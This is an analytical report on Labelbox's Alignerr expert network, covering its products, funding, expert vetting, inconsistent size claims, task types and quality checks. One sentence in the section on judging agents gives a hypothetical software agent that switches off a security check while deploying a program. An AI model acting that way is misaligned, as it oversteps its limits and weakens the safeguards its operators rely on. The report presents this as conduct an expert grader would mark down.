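# Alignerr: Labelbox's expert network for AI training data

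## What Alignerr is and how customers buy its experts' work

Alignerr is a network of specialists, including scientists, programmers, doctors and lawyers, who write, compare and grade material for training and testing AI models. Labelbox, a software and data company in San Francisco, recruits these specialists, runs the network and sells their work to companies that build AI. In its marketing, Labelbox also calls individual members "Alignerrs".

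Alignerr was publicly recruiting by about mid-2024, though its exact launch date is unclear. In *AI Training for Neuroscience (Freelance, Remote)*, a job advertisement from around June, Labelbox stated that it operated Alignerr. In *Alignerr*, a documentation page online by early July, Labelbox called the network a "data labeling community", though "labeling" is an old and slightly misleading word for what these people do.

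### From tagging images to judging answers

Labeling data means attaching the answer that a model should learn. When Labelbox started in 2018, this mostly meant people around the world tagging images, videos and snippets of text so that a model could learn to tag them the same way. Manu Sharma, Labelbox's co-founder and chief executive, recounted the history in *The Data Factory*, a mid-2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that Labelbox sponsored. Large language models learn most of what they know from enormous amounts of unlabeled text. People now contribute mainly during post-training, the later stage that turns the raw model into a usable assistant. Deciding which of two answers about a drug interaction is better takes someone who knows pharmacology, whereas almost anyone can mark the cars in a photograph.

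Preference data records which of two or more model answers a person judged better, often with reasons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this data to build a measure of quality, then trains the model to produce answers that score well on it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned measure with a check. For example, the model makes many attempts at a programming task, and training shifts it toward the attempts that pass the tests. The same method works for math problems with numerical answers.

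Most professional work has no such test, so an expert can instead write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted. A second model, the grader, scores each attempt against the rubric. A reinforcement learning environment also provides a simulated workplace or software system where the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. Sharma calls these environments gyms.

Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, asked Sharma, in effect, whether labs still need experts once checks run automatically. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown with its R1-Zero model that a model can learn math and coding quite well without human-written examples of reasoning, although it then behaved oddly, for instance by switching languages. Sharma partly agreed, saying that labs had asked academics to write out their reasoning step by step, but people were bad at it, and most labs moved on to collecting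 a problem, a solution and a way of grading. According to Sharma, experts are still needed to define good work, including the edge cases that synthetic data cannot supply. Sharma sells this service, but the argument is fairly strong for work that cannot be checked automatically. It is weaker for math and code, where models can learn much from automatic checks.

### How a software company came to run a workforce

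Labelbox began by building software for organizing labeling, not by supplying people. Manu Sharma, Brian Rieger and Daniel Rasmuson, who came from aerospace and software engineering, spent the company's earliest days interviewing potential customers, according to First Round Review's *Labelbox’s Path to PMF*. When the venture capital firm a16z announced its investment in 2020, it suggested that Labelbox could become for data what GitHub is for code. In January 2022 Labelbox still described its product as a "command center" through which data scientists worked with scattered annotation teams.

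Then much of the market for that software changed. In the a16z podcast *AI's Unsung Hero* (Sharma and Bornstein, 2025), Sharma recalls that companies that might once have trained their own models began renting general ones and adapting them. The bigger opportunity lay with the AI labs and large cloud companies, which were spending billions on models and data. Sharma says the change was hard for Labelbox, whose engineers, designers and salespeople all worked the way they would at a software company. Alignerr therefore met a commercial need for Labelbox as well as a technical need for the labs.

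Sharma, whose company sells training data, told The Cognitive Revolution that each frontier lab (a company developing the most capable models) was probably spending over $1 billion a year on data. The interview took place shortly after Meta's roughly $15 billion deal with Scale AI, a rival data supplier whose chief executive left to join Meta. Labenz said other labs were rushing to secure their data supply, and Sharma said some work had moved between suppliers as a result.

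### Three ways to buy

On November 13, 2024, Labelbox (2024) announced Alignerr Connect, a service for hiring the network's experts directly. It also set out the buyer's options, which differ mainly in who manages the work.

| | Software alone | Managed labeling services | Alignerr Connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the experts | The customer, from its own staff or hires | Labelbox, from Alignerr | The customer, from Alignerr |
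| Who directs them | The customer | Labelbox | The customer |
| Who answers for quality | The customer | Labelbox | The customer for the data, Labelbox for the vetting |

The bottom row is partly an inference from who runs the work. Labelbox does not specify in its service descriptions who bears the cost if a delivered dataset is poor. A buyer would want to settle this first in a contract.

Customers can buy the software alone, without Alignerr experts. This suits companies that already employ people with the scarce knowledge they need. On The Cognitive Revolution, Sharma gave the examples of pharmaceutical, robotics and medical imaging firms, and companies automating medical coding, which translates patient care into the codes that American insurers require. Such companies have to find or train people who know the field's peculiarities, and they run the whole operation themselves, sometimes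 with Labelbox's help.

With managed services, the customer hands most of that over to Labelbox. Labelbox says its staff first help settle the project's categories, workflow and written instructions. It then picks a dedicated team from Alignerr and has them do a small calibration batch, with first results promised, or at least aimed for, within 24 hours. Training and revision continue until the work reaches an agreed standard, and then production starts. Labelbox's staff keep watching for unusual cases, while the customer can follow output, quality and the experts' screen activity on dashboards. The person running the project day to day may also be a contractor, judging by Labelbox's job advertisement *Project Lead, Alignerr (Contract)*.

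This arrangement is meant to save time and spare the customer from managing a temporary workforce. Sharma contrasts it with staffing agencies that help labs hire specialists in bulk. He says that more often than not a lab wants finished data, and hiring is only one part of producing it. The drawback is that the supplier also reports on the quality of its own work. A customer can guard against that by having its own specialists regrade a sample of each delivery without seeing the original grades. Labelbox also advertises the service at "half the cost" but gives no baseline, so the claim is of little use for comparing suppliers.

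Alignerr Connect is for companies that already have a data operation but lack people. Labelbox's product page, *Alignerr Connect*, describes a process that runs through Labelbox's software. The customer filters experts by skill and experience, then opens their profiles, which include interview transcripts, assessment scores and figures from earlier projects, such as the rework rate (how often a person's work had to be redone). The customer then selects experts and sends a request. Labelbox's staff follow up, so the service is closer to a staffing agency with a searchable catalog than to a marketplace where customers hire experts directly.

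The customer controls who does the work and how, but it also has to write the instructions, supervise the experts and check their work. The past scores are of limited help, because Labelbox compiled them and a low rework rate on an easy project may not carry over to a hard one. A paid trial on the customer's own material would be a better guide.

Ideogram, which makes image-generating models, was the only customer Labelbox presented at the launch. Its chief executive, Mohammad Norouzi, said the company had used Connect to build a labeling team quickly with its own screening criteria, which is reasonable testimony that the service worked as described. Labelbox also credited Connect in part for Ideogram's first place for overall preference on a leaderboard of image models, which Labelbox itself ran. The ranking may well have been fair, but it doesn't show how much the experts contributed, because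 Labelbox offered no comparison with an Ideogram model trained without the new team's data.

### Horizon and Recursion

By late 2026 Labelbox was presenting itself quite differently. In its November company profile, it divided its history into three stages: the labeling software of 2018; Horizon, its line of reinforcement learning environments for frontier labs; and Recursion, a platform on which other businesses run and improve AI agents. The profile does not mention Alignerr by name.

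Labelbox still runs Alignerr. In early December 2026, its Horizon product page, *Environments for post-training, at scale*, listed Alignerr as "our expert network", with more than four million knowledge workers. The company still invites people to join on its other pages. It bought the sales-automation company Upcraft in February to help it recruit (Labelbox, 2026), and a16z's *Careers at Labelbox* carried an advertisement for a recruiter of specialized experts as recently as September. Labelbox once sold the experts' labor as a separate product, and it now also builds that labor into another product.

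Labelbox illustrates how with a task from accounts payable. An expert who knows the job writes a brief for matching each invoice against the purchase order and delivery receipt, and for handling awkward cases such as a partial delivery. Labelbox then builds the simulated accounting system, inbox and spreadsheets, along with a grader that checks whether the model flagged a price mismatch and avoided paying a duplicate. After automated checks and another expert review, Labelbox adjusts the difficulty to a target pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Difficulty matters because a model learns very little from a task it always or never solves, since every attempt earns the same score.

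Experts also supply preference data for Horizon by comparing whole agent runs, since a run can pass every mechanical check and still be work no competent colleague would accept. It is less clear how much of the grading they design. Labelbox says on the Horizon page that it builds the graders itself from the experts' briefs, but in its profile it calls the graders "expert-written".

Labelbox cites a November 2026 test as evidence that its data works. After Labelbox trained a model called Inkling 2 Small on its science and engineering data, the share of tasks the model solved on the first attempt rose from 5.2% to 21.5%, measured on tasks kept out of the training. Labelbox ran the test itself, and without a comparison against another supplier's data, it is unclear how much of the gain depended on Alignerr's experts.

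In *Introducing Recursion*, published on June 24, 2026, Labelbox proposes to turn a business's own workflows into environments, score its agents' runs there, and use the scored runs to train a smaller specialist model. The expertise comes from the customer's employees and records, and Labelbox does not mention Alignerr in the announcement. If Recursion becomes the fastest-growing part of Labelbox's business, Alignerr could matter less to the company even while the network keeps recruiting.

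Labelbox leads its published results for Recursion with a comparison on unseen finance tasks, in which a tuned model with 35 billion parameters solved 37% at the first attempt and an untuned model more than eleven times its size solved 20%. In the same set of figures, however, the larger model has a slightly higher average score, 0.25 to 0.23.

### The October 2026 financing

Labelbox (2026) announced its Series E funding round on October 14. According to Bipsiq's *Labelbox Raises Over $100 Million in Series E Funding* (2026), the company raised more than $100 million, partly in equity and partly as a credit facility, at a pre-money valuation (its value before the new investment) of $1.25 billion. Infinitum Partners led the round, and other investors included a16z, B Capital and Wipro Ventures. Labelbox raised its previous round, a $110 million Series D led by SoftBank's Vision Fund II, in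 January 2022, before it expanded into expert services. The new money is for Horizon and Recursion.

Labelbox has not disclosed how the $100 million is split between equity and credit, who the lender is, or how much credit it has drawn, according to an article by the news site DevCuration reproduced on *Labelbox*, the company's page on the job site Simplify. A credit facility is money that a company can borrow and must repay, so investors may have put in much less than $100 million. Simplify's total of $288.9 million raised seems to add the full $100 million, including the credit, to the earlier $189 million.

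When it announced the financing, Labelbox said it had more than 400 customers, including over 90% of the leading US AI labs. It also claimed profitability in 2026 and more than fivefold growth in a year. It published no audited accounts to support these claims and did not say what had grown fivefold, which could be revenue, orders, or something narrower. Weeks later, its Horizon page still showed "250+" customers, perhaps because the figure was out of date or counted something else. That page also applies the 90% figure to leading frontier labs and large cloud companies together, rather than to leading US labs. Labelbox does not list the members of either group.

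Labelbox has not disclosed how much of its revenue depends on Alignerr. Customers can get the experts' work as managed labeling, through Connect, or inside a Horizon environment, but the company does not break down revenue among these or between them and its software. Labelbox's fivefold growth therefore does not show whether Alignerr's experts did much more work.

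## How experts are recruited and vetted, and what the size figures count

In a late-2024 job advertisement, *Full-Stack Engineer, Alignerr*, Labelbox described the system it was building as an "internet-scale platform for hiring and onboarding". Most public information about the hiring process comes from Labelbox's help pages for applicants, which have no fixed dates and do not always agree.

### Finding applicants

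Many people arrive through advertisements, some of which appear well beyond Labelbox's own site, and some of the work does not require a specialist. Punto Convergente, a site at the Catholic University of Argentina, shared an advertisement that required strong reading and writing skills but no experience with AI. It described an application of 10 to 15 minutes, consisting of a résumé, a short screening and then project matching. Another advertisement, Alignerr's *Remote AI Training & Domain Expert*, was aimed at specialists but also open to senior undergraduates, and everyone who replied received an automated email with a sign-up link.

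Labelbox also approaches people directly, and it bought Upcraft in February 2026 to do more of this with software. Upcraft, founded in 2021, made AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) for sales teams. Labelbox wanted the same agents to recruit experts, keep in touch with them and support them after they joined. Upcraft's chief executive, Greg Caplan, took charge of growing the network. AI sales agents typically look for likely buyers, write to each one and follow up, so their obvious use in recruiting is to reach people who never look at job boards, such as a cardiologist or a tax lawyer.

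Labelbox has not described how the agents choose whom to contact or said how many working experts they have brought in, and it announced no change to vetting. People still do part of the work. In summer 2026, a16z's job board listed an opening for an onboarding specialist in India, in addition to the one for a recruiter.

### From résumé to first project

According to Alignerr's onboarding guide, an applicant signs in with a Google account and uploads a résumé. The software uses the résumé to fill in a profile, which the applicant can correct. The applicant also chooses whether to be available through Alignerr Connect and confirms a phone number by text message.

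Applicants next go through an identity check by Persona, an outside service. The applicant photographs an official document and takes a selfie, and Persona compares the two. The onboarding guide places this check before the interview, but on another help page, *Persona Identity Verification*, Labelbox tells applicants that it asks for the check only when it matches them with a project or accepts their job application. Labelbox may have changed the order. If the second page is current, someone can belong to the network for months without proving who they are.

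An AI called Zara then interviews the applicant for about 15 minutes. Some applicants take further tests in a language or specialist subject. Labelbox also picks some people based on their stated experience, and human interviewers assess their native-language proficiency and other skills. Those who pass must sign a contract before they can use Labelbox's software and the network's discussion forum.

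Experts don't always get work as soon as they sign a contract. Labelbox tells new members that the wait varies because a lab trains its model on one batch of data before it knows what it needs next. Each new project also has its own entry test. Labelbox's *FAQs* describes this as typically a sample task scored against ground truth, or answers the company already accepts as correct. Customers can have a test made to their own design. The entry test is probably the most useful check in the process because it is the closest to the actual job.

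Labelbox continues to rate experts after they start work. Its *Inside the data factory* (2024) describes an "Alignerr trust score" that draws on a person's past accuracy, consistency, completion rate and ability to handle complex assignments. High scorers may get harder or more critical tasks, while low scorers may get extra training or closer supervision. Labelbox has not published how it weights these factors or the score at which it stops giving someone work.

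It is hard to tell how much vetting a given expert has had. In the 2024 article, Labelbox describes four stages: a screening for advanced degrees or extensive coding experience, a test of reasoning, a simulated problem from the person's field, and a technical interview. In its *FAQs*, it promises only a role-specific "screening interview or assessment" before the project test. According to Alignerr's interview help page, some specializations need no interview. Customers who want all four stages may want to request them explicitly.

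### Zara, the AI interviewer

Zara talks with applicants live on camera, in a language they choose, and tailors its questions to their skills and experience. Labelbox uses the result to decide whether to move an applicant forward and which projects might suit them. Connect customers later see the transcript beside the scores in the applicant's profile. The transcript is more useful than a score alone because, for example, a customer's pharmacologist can read how a candidate reasons about a drug interaction and judge that reasoning.

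But this depends on Zara asking that sort of question. In Glassdoor's *Data Annotation Interview* (2025), one applicant called the interview smooth and said it went over "surface level resume questions". One anonymous review is weak evidence, but Labelbox also calls the interview a "preliminary check". A transcript of such an interview would mostly show whether someone can talk fluently about their career.

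The data firm micro1 also has an AI interviewer called Zara. The evidence suggests that the two are separate products, although aitrainer.work's *Zara AI Interview* treats them as one. Labelbox calls Zara its own on the Connect page, and in April 2025 it applied to register the name as a US trademark for AI interviewing software. According to trademarkregistration.app's *ZARA*, Labelbox gave December 10, 2024 as the date of first use. micro1 (2025) announced the name for its own recruiting agent on March 28, less than three weeks before Labelbox filed.

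The two companies also describe different interviews. micro1's *Zara* describes a 20- to 40-minute conversation run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which every rejected applicant receives a report on their strengths and gaps. Labelbox's interview is shorter, and its applicants get no feedback. Neither company appears to have explained why they share the name Zara, and it is possible that both use the same supplier. GleanMark's *Labelbox, Inc* now lists Labelbox's trademark application as abandoned, without giving a reason, though the onboarding guide still names Zara. Results from micro1's interviewer are not evidence about Labelbox's.

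### How the vetting can fail

Labelbox advertises "credential verification", but under that heading it describes skills tests and performance on real tasks. It does not describe contacting universities or checking medical or legal registers to confirm that applicants hold the degrees or licenses they claim. Persona checks that an applicant's face matches an identity document, which does not confirm their qualifications.

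This is defensible for much of the work, since a self-taught programmer who passes a hard test is more useful than a weak graduate. It is a problem when the customer has promised someone else that licensed doctors checked its data. Many licensing registers are public, so that customer could ask for license numbers and check a sample against them.

The public profiles in Labelbox's *Alignerr Connect Trainers* are mostly short summaries that appear to restate résumés, which is a reason for some caution about the specializations they list. One profile lists data science and software engineering among the specializations of a person with a degree in art, music and performance, whose only listed job is training AI for another company. The person may well have those skills, but the profile shows no test result to support them.

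Applicants can also get a model to answer for them. Labelbox says in Alignerr's *How can I troubleshoot and retake a Zara interview* that it reviews interview videos and permanently deactivates anyone it finds cheating or misrepresenting themselves. It does not say how reviewers recognize a candidate reading from a second screen, or how many they catch. A project test scored against known answers gives little protection, because a good enough model will pass it too. Cheating of this kind matters more here than in ordinary hiring, because a lab paying for human judgment to improve its model could be getting another model's judgment instead. A customer can check for it by asking experts to defend a few of their grades in a live conversation.

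The identity check has a similar limit. Labelbox describes it as happening once and does not mention any later check that the same person is still using the account.

In 2024 Gener, a biomedical scientist with a PhD, complained on Labelbox's community forum about failing a biology test supplied by the testing company TestGorilla. In the post, *"Failed" biology assessment; very sure I scored above 80%*, Gener described the questions as basic, reported that one was badly worded, and expected to have missed perhaps one. A staff member looked up the result and replied that it was well under 80% and that the pass mark could change at any time. Gener asked to see the questions but did not get them in that exchange. Without a review of the individual answers, it is unclear whether Gener misjudged the test or the answer key was wrong.

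Applicants now get even less information. In Alignerr's *How do I know if I passed an assessment or interview*, Labelbox says that it does not share individual results or scores, and that people move forward if their profile is a strong match for current opportunities. An applicant who hears nothing may therefore have scored poorly, or there may be no current demand for their expertise. Errors in a test are unlikely to be noticed when the people it wrongly fails cannot see their results.

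Some obstacles are unrelated to skill. Labelbox warns applicants that their video may be flagged or interrupted if they don't answer Zara promptly, which is a problem for people who pause to think or have a slow connection. Persona also rejects documents from countries not on its list.

Labelbox does not appear to have published any study of whether Zara's interviews or the skills tests predict good work. It has the records to do one, since it holds interview results, test scores and rework rates for the same people. The simplest study would compare interview scores with later accuracy on tasks with known answers. But the people who failed never did any tasks, so to find out whether the interview rejects able people, Labelbox would have to admit some low scorers and see how they did.

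### What the size figures count

Labelbox has published several figures for the network's size in less than two years. The earliest in the table is from Labelbox's *An economic report on the human expertise fueling frontier AI* (2025). The January figures come from a mirror of Labelbox's former home page, *The data factory for AI teams*. The 2.6 million figure comes from Labelbox's page for the network, *Real-world grounding signal, at the scale frontier AI demands*, as it stood in early July 2026, and Simplify repeats it. By December 1, Labelbox had raised the number on that page to four million.

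| Date | People | Countries | Degrees and licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | "Millions" of domain experts | 70+ | 11% doctorates, 33% master's degrees |
| January 2026 | 1 million+ knowledge workers | 40+ | 50,000+ PhDs, 200,000+ master's degrees, 85,000+ licensed professionals |
| February 2026 | Over 1 million domain experts | Not given | Not given |
| July 2026 | 2.6 million+ contributors | 40+ | Same as January |
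| December 2026 | 4 million+ contributors | 40+ | Same as January |

The network seems to shrink from "millions" to one million and then quadruple within a year. Labelbox does not define "expert", "knowledge worker" or "contributor", so some of the change may come from counting different things. The Upcraft agents may also have brought in many sign-ups.

The degree counts stayed the same while the total rose by three million. Labelbox probably didn't update them, since it is unlikely that almost none of the three million people added has a PhD. If the counts were current, the share of PhDs would have fallen from about 5% in January to 1.9% in July and 1.25% in December. A customer looking for scientists cannot tell from these figures whether Alignerr has more of them than a year ago.

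The country figures are also inconsistent. On the December page, Labelbox claims "40+" countries, then names ten and adds "50 additional countries", for a total of 60. In its July 2025 report, it had claimed more than 70. It said the United States contributed most, with strong contributions from the United Kingdom, Canada, India, the Philippines and Vietnam.

In the same report, Labelbox says 80% of its contributors have at least a bachelor's degree, but its breakdown puts the share at 91%. It lists 47% with bachelor's degrees, 33% with master's degrees, 11% with doctorates, 5% with associate degrees, 2% with high school diplomas and 2% with GEDs, the US equivalent of a diploma. These shares add up to 100%, and the 80% figure apparently leaves out the doctorates. The higher figure is plausible for this kind of work, since Oxford Economics (2025), in a study for the rival supplier Scale AI,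 found that 84% of the US data annotators it surveyed had at least a bachelor's degree.

Those shares cannot describe the whole network, however. If "millions" means at least two million people, 11% would be 220,000 PhDs, more than four times the 50,000 that Labelbox advertised six months later. The shares more likely describe a smaller group, perhaps the people who had done some work or completed a profile.

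### The "top 3%"

In September 2024 Labelbox said that it accepted just 3% of applicants. Two months later it was also offering access to "the top 3% of data talent" and said its acceptance rate was lower than Harvard's. An acceptance rate is the share of applicants admitted, while a "top 3%" is a share of some ranked population, which Labelbox does not specify. If that population were a network of one million, the top 3% would be 30,000 people.

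The 3% acceptance rate does not fit the size figures if those figures count only accepted experts. At that rate, a network of one million would have needed about 33 million applicants, and one of four million about 133 million. Unless Labelbox has become far less selective since 2024, its totals must include people who have not passed vetting.

If the four million are instead all applicants, a 3% acceptance rate means 120,000 people have been accepted, fewer than the 200,000 master's degrees Labelbox advertises. The degree counts must then include people it has not accepted, so a customer could not assume that "50,000+ PhDs" means 50,000 vetted scientists.

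Even an accurate 3% acceptance rate would be weak evidence of quality, because the rate depends on how many people apply as well as on how good they have to be. micro1's *The 1,400 Hiring Sprint* reports that the company drew more than 100,000 applicants when it needed about 1,400 experts in a month, a rate of roughly 1.4%. If twice as many people had applied for the same number of places, the rate would have halved even if the experts hired were no better.

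### How many people actually work

Labelbox has not published how many contributors are active, meaning paid within a stated period. The best clue is from its September 2024 article, in which the company said people had worked over 200,000 hours the month before. That is equivalent to about 1,200 people working full time or 4,600 working ten hours a week. Some of them may not have come through Alignerr, since Labelbox also mentions an in-house labeling team.

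Labelbox said the same month produced over 50 million annotations. That comes to about 250 per hour worked, or one every 14 seconds. The pace suggests that much of the work was quick labeling rather than the slow expert judgment Labelbox now advertises, although one task can yield many annotations and software may have made some of them.

An outside estimate is in the same range. Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company, put the number of employees at 3,566 in September 2025, up 81% in a year (*How many employees work at Alignerr*, 2025). The experts are contractors, so Revelio Labs is probably counting people who name Alignerr as their employer in online profiles. That would miss anyone who leaves the work off their profile and include some people who signed up but never got a project.

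Both figures are old, and the workforce may have grown a great deal since. But ten times the 4,600 part-time workers of 2024 would still be only about 1% of four million. For a customer who needs fifty Japanese-speaking tax lawyers, the total is less useful than the number of such lawyers who have passed the identity check and a project test, and how many of those Labelbox has paid in the past 90 days.

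## What the experts do and how their work is checked

An expert who has passed a project's entry test reads the instructions and opens the first task, either in Labelbox's editor or on an outside platform. Labelbox also sells the editor to companies that use their own staff, so Alignerr's experts may not use every feature it has. The last column of the table shows how strong the evidence is for Alignerr's network itself.

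| Task | What the expert sees | What the expert produces | What the customer can use it for | Evidence that Alignerr's experts do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating and ranking | Two or more answers to one prompt | An order or scores, with reasons | Preference data, comparing models | Good |
| Rewriting | A flawed answer | A corrected one | Examples for a model to imitate | Thinner: a job advertisement and a directory |
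| Chat evaluation | A conversation of several turns | Ratings of single messages or the whole | Finding weak spots, preference data | Good |
| Images, audio, video | A picture, clip or script | Labels, ratings or recordings | Models that see, hear or speak | Images and voice; video mostly for Labelbox generally |
| Writing problems | A topic, or a document to build on | A question and worked solution | Training and test questions | Good for questions with answers, less clear for very hard ones |
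| Rubrics and graders | A task that needs a score | Criteria, or scores against them | Automatic grading | Good for scoring; unclear who writes the graders |
| Judging an agent | A record of its actions | A ranking of several records | Training agents | Good |

Most of the evidence comes from *What is Labelbox?*, Alignerr's guide for new labelers, and the page where Labelbox offers the network's work to AI labs. The directory entry is Listiller's *About Alignerr (By Labelbox)*.

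Labelbox's *Multimodal chat evaluation* describes an editor that can show answers from up to ten models side by side. Labelbox hides the models' names so that a rater's opinion of a company does not affect the ranking. An Alignerr advertisement, copied on aitrainer.work as *Senior Software Engineer*, asks programmers to rank pairs of AI-written solutions on correctness, quality and engineering practice.

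The editor also supports finer judgments, though it is unclear how often Alignerr's experts make them. In one experimental feature, an expert marks each step of an answer as correct, neutral or incorrect, explains any error, and has the model start again from the faulty step. Unlike a ranking, this shows where the reasoning went wrong. In fact-checking, experts can also choose "Can't confidently assess", which is useful because a specialist who has to judge an unfamiliar claim will sometimes guess.

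One job can combine several tasks. In Alignerr's *Software Engineer, Objective-C* role, the expert reviews AI-written code for memory safety, corrects its flaws, solves programming problems and explains the solutions. Other work doesn't require a specialist. Aitrainer.work describes a voice project called Rainforest, in which people record short phrases, stories and background sound, and need only a clear voice and a quiet room.

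Writing a good hard problem takes far longer. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a test that Meta built from 820 original problems. Each problem took about 11 hours of experts' time, including the solution, rubric and reviews. The GIM experts had to write criteria that a grader could apply without seeing the solution. For example, "Calculates the length of side AB" would not be enough, because the criterion must also give the correct length, 12 meters.

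To judge an agent, an expert reads a record that may run to hundreds of actions. In Labelbox's example, the expert decides whether a software agent deployed a program in safe steps that a person could follow. Two agents might both get the program running, but an engineer would mark down the one that switched off a security check along the way.

### An illustration: three lawyers and a contract

Suppose a small business asks a model whether it can end a supply contract early, and the model gives two answers. Three lawyers compare them, and two prefer answer A while one prefers answer B.

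Three lawyers make three pairs, and only one pair agrees, so pairwise agreement is one in three. That is the lowest possible figure when three people choose between two answers, because at least two of them must agree.

A developer can turn votes like these into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A is the logistic function of the gap between the two answers' scores:

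P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

If the chance is two-thirds, e^(−gap) is one-half, so the gap is ln 2, or about 0.69. A gap of zero would mean an even split. But three votes are weak evidence for any particular gap. Even if lawyers in general were evenly divided, three picked at random would split two to one three times out of four. This is one reason developers fit scores to many comparisons at once.

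Suppose the lawyers instead score answer A against a rubric that gives 5 points for correctly saying whether the contract allows an early exit, 3 for stating the notice deadline, and 2 for advising the business to get any agreement in writing. Answer A meets the first and third criteria, so it scores 7 out of 10.

The rubric shows what was missing, which the 0.69 does not, but its weights are also judgments. An answer that meets only the first criterion scores 5, and so does one that gets the main question wrong but meets the other two. A lawyer who thinks a missed deadline ruins the advice would consider 7 too generous.

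### Setting up a project

In October 2025 Labelbox published a small software package for managing Alignerr projects. Managers can use it to create a project, set separate pay rates for labelers and reviewers, attach subject domains and tags, and manage the people assigned. The package's short public description does not mention quality control.

Coordinators set up the review process for each project. In an undated job advertisement for a coordinator, Alignerr said the coordinator's team would oversee more than 250,000 hours of work a month, so reviewers have a lot of work to check.

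In the default process described in Labelbox's *Workflows*, an expert does the task, a reviewer accepts or rejects it, and rejected work goes back for correction. A manager can add more reviews or send only a random share of the work to them. Suspicious work, such as a task finished unusually fast, can go to a separate queue. The software keeps a history of each item, so a customer can see who reviewed it and when.

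Alignerr tells its labelers only that peers or team leads may review "some" of their work. If 50 answers in a batch of 1,000 are wrong and reviewers check a random tenth of the batch, they will see about five of the errors, and the other 45 will reach the customer unless something else catches them. Customers should therefore ask what share of the work is checked before relying on a claim that it was reviewed.

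### What the checks catch and miss

Labelbox can mix benchmarks, which are tasks with known answers, into a labeler's work. According to Labelbox's *Benchmark*, the first five tasks in a labeler's queue are benchmarks, and each later task has a 10% chance of being one. Benchmarks are good at catching carelessness, though a labeler who knows the pattern can take extra care at the start. They mostly support fixed choices and marks on images or text. They don't support rankings or free-text answers, which make up much of what Labelbox sells as expert work.

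For other work, Labelbox describes having two people do the same task independently. Software compares the results, and an expert reviewer settles any difference. This catches slips and individual misunderstandings, but it works badly when experts share an error. Suppose two lawyers each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of the questions. If both learned the same outdated rule, they could be wrong together on all 10%, and the software would find no differences to send to the reviewer.

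Labelbox calls this problem "high precision, low accuracy". It recommends revising the known answers and having an expert look for systematic bias. But for preference tasks, it also recommends creating the known answers from the raters' consensus and having highly trusted people verify them. If those people share the raters' error, the known answers will be wrong too, and the one lawyer who has the law right will be marked down. A specialist from outside the network would be a better check.

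Labelbox says that when several people have done the same task, its software treats the first submission as the consensus until a reviewer picks another. If the dissenting lawyer in the example had submitted first, that lawyer's choice would be the consensus by default.

Vague instructions often lower agreement between raters, and Labelbox lists poor instructions first among the likely causes of low agreement. The threshold for acceptable agreement depends on the measure. Labelbox generally considers agreement above 75% to 80% good. It also uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than guessing. When raters choose between two options that are equally popular overall, 80% agreement gives an alpha of only about 0.6, which Labelbox classes as poor. An alpha of 0.8, which it calls "satisfactory", requires about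 90% agreement. It therefore helps customers to ask which measure a supplier is quoting.

Low agreement can also reflect legitimate differences in judgment. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that people judging answers may weigh accuracy, brevity and empathy differently without anyone being mistaken. If Labelbox retrains the lawyers until they all agree, the customer may not learn that competent lawyers differ. Vague instructions can also cause errors without causing disagreement. If the instructions don't name a country and all three lawyers assume US law, their agreement scores will be high even if the customer needed another country's law. The calibration batch is the best chance to catch this, provided the customer's own specialist reads it.

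Automated review is cheap enough to run on every piece of work. Labelbox has a language model score and comment on each one, and a manager can send anything below a chosen score to a human reviewer. The model should catch missing steps and thin explanations, but it is less likely to catch a plausible error that it would make itself.

This kind of review is probably weakest at catching answers pasted from a chatbot, because it tends to score fluent, well-organized text highly. The rival network Handshake AI forbids its experts from using language models in their work. Alignerr does not appear to have published a similar rule, although individual projects may have one.

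A ban would also need careful wording, because Labelbox builds AI help into the work. The editor can suggest improvements to an expert's code and grammar, and a manager can have a model draft labels for people to correct. Labelbox acknowledges that these drafts can introduce bias. In the same guide, it gives managers a sample instruction telling labelers to use the model's feedback to improve a response. A customer that wants purely human writing should say so and have these features turned off. It could also put a sample of the prompts to the leading chatbots and check whether the experts' answers are suspiciously similar to the chatbots'.

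The screen activity on Labelbox's dashboards mainly shows whether someone was at the computer. According to Labelbox's *Hubstaff timer*, experts cannot submit work in the editor unless Hubstaff, an outside time tracker, is running. Hubstaff can take up to three screenshots every ten minutes but does not record keystrokes, and its screenshots would not show an expert using a chatbot on a phone. Alignerr's *Log time for external projects* tells experts on outside projects through Alignerr Connect to use a browser extension that also takes screenshots.

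Activity can also understate how much someone is working. According to Labelbox's *Alignerr FAQs*, the editor's timer pauses after five minutes without activity, so a lawyer reading a long contract on paper looks idle.

In September 2024 Labelbox offered a guarantee that customers would pay only for data that met an agreed standard of quality, throughput and efficiency. Its managed services page does not mention the guarantee, so a buyer would want it written into the contract. If the contract defines quality as agreement between experts, the customer will pay in full for data that the experts all got wrong in the same way.

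### What "aligning" a model means here

Alignerr uses the word "alignment" more narrowly than AI safety researchers, who usually mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, including in situations its developers did not foresee. Alignerr says its experts align models by creating high-quality data in their fields. The experts supply judgments about good behavior, and the customer decides whether to train on them, use them to test a model, or leave them out.

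The customer also decides much of what counts as good. Labelbox calls the model's creator "the ultimate judge" when a question has no clear right answer, and says the instructions should express that creator's point of view. A doctor may therefore have to prefer an answer they would not give, for example if they would send more patients to the emergency room than the instructions recommend. This seems common in the field. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) notes that projects that collect preferences often have people apply an outside rubric. Its own study, of 3,603 people in five countries, told participants to follow their own opinions instead.

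Developers then pool each person's work with other people's and often with AI-generated data. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) concludes that this makes it nearly impossible to judge one annotator from the finished model. Labs publish little that would help. For Google's Gemini models, *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found no figure for the volume of preference data and no specific account of how Google screened or trained the people who provided it.

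### Can AI graders replace the experts?

In July 2025 Labelbox listed questions its experts help settle, such as whether a model giving legal advice should hedge or sound confident, and whether an agent should follow a user's explicit request or infer a broader intent. It wrote that "only humans can answer them reliably". Labelbox sells human judgment, so the claim needs checking against other evidence.

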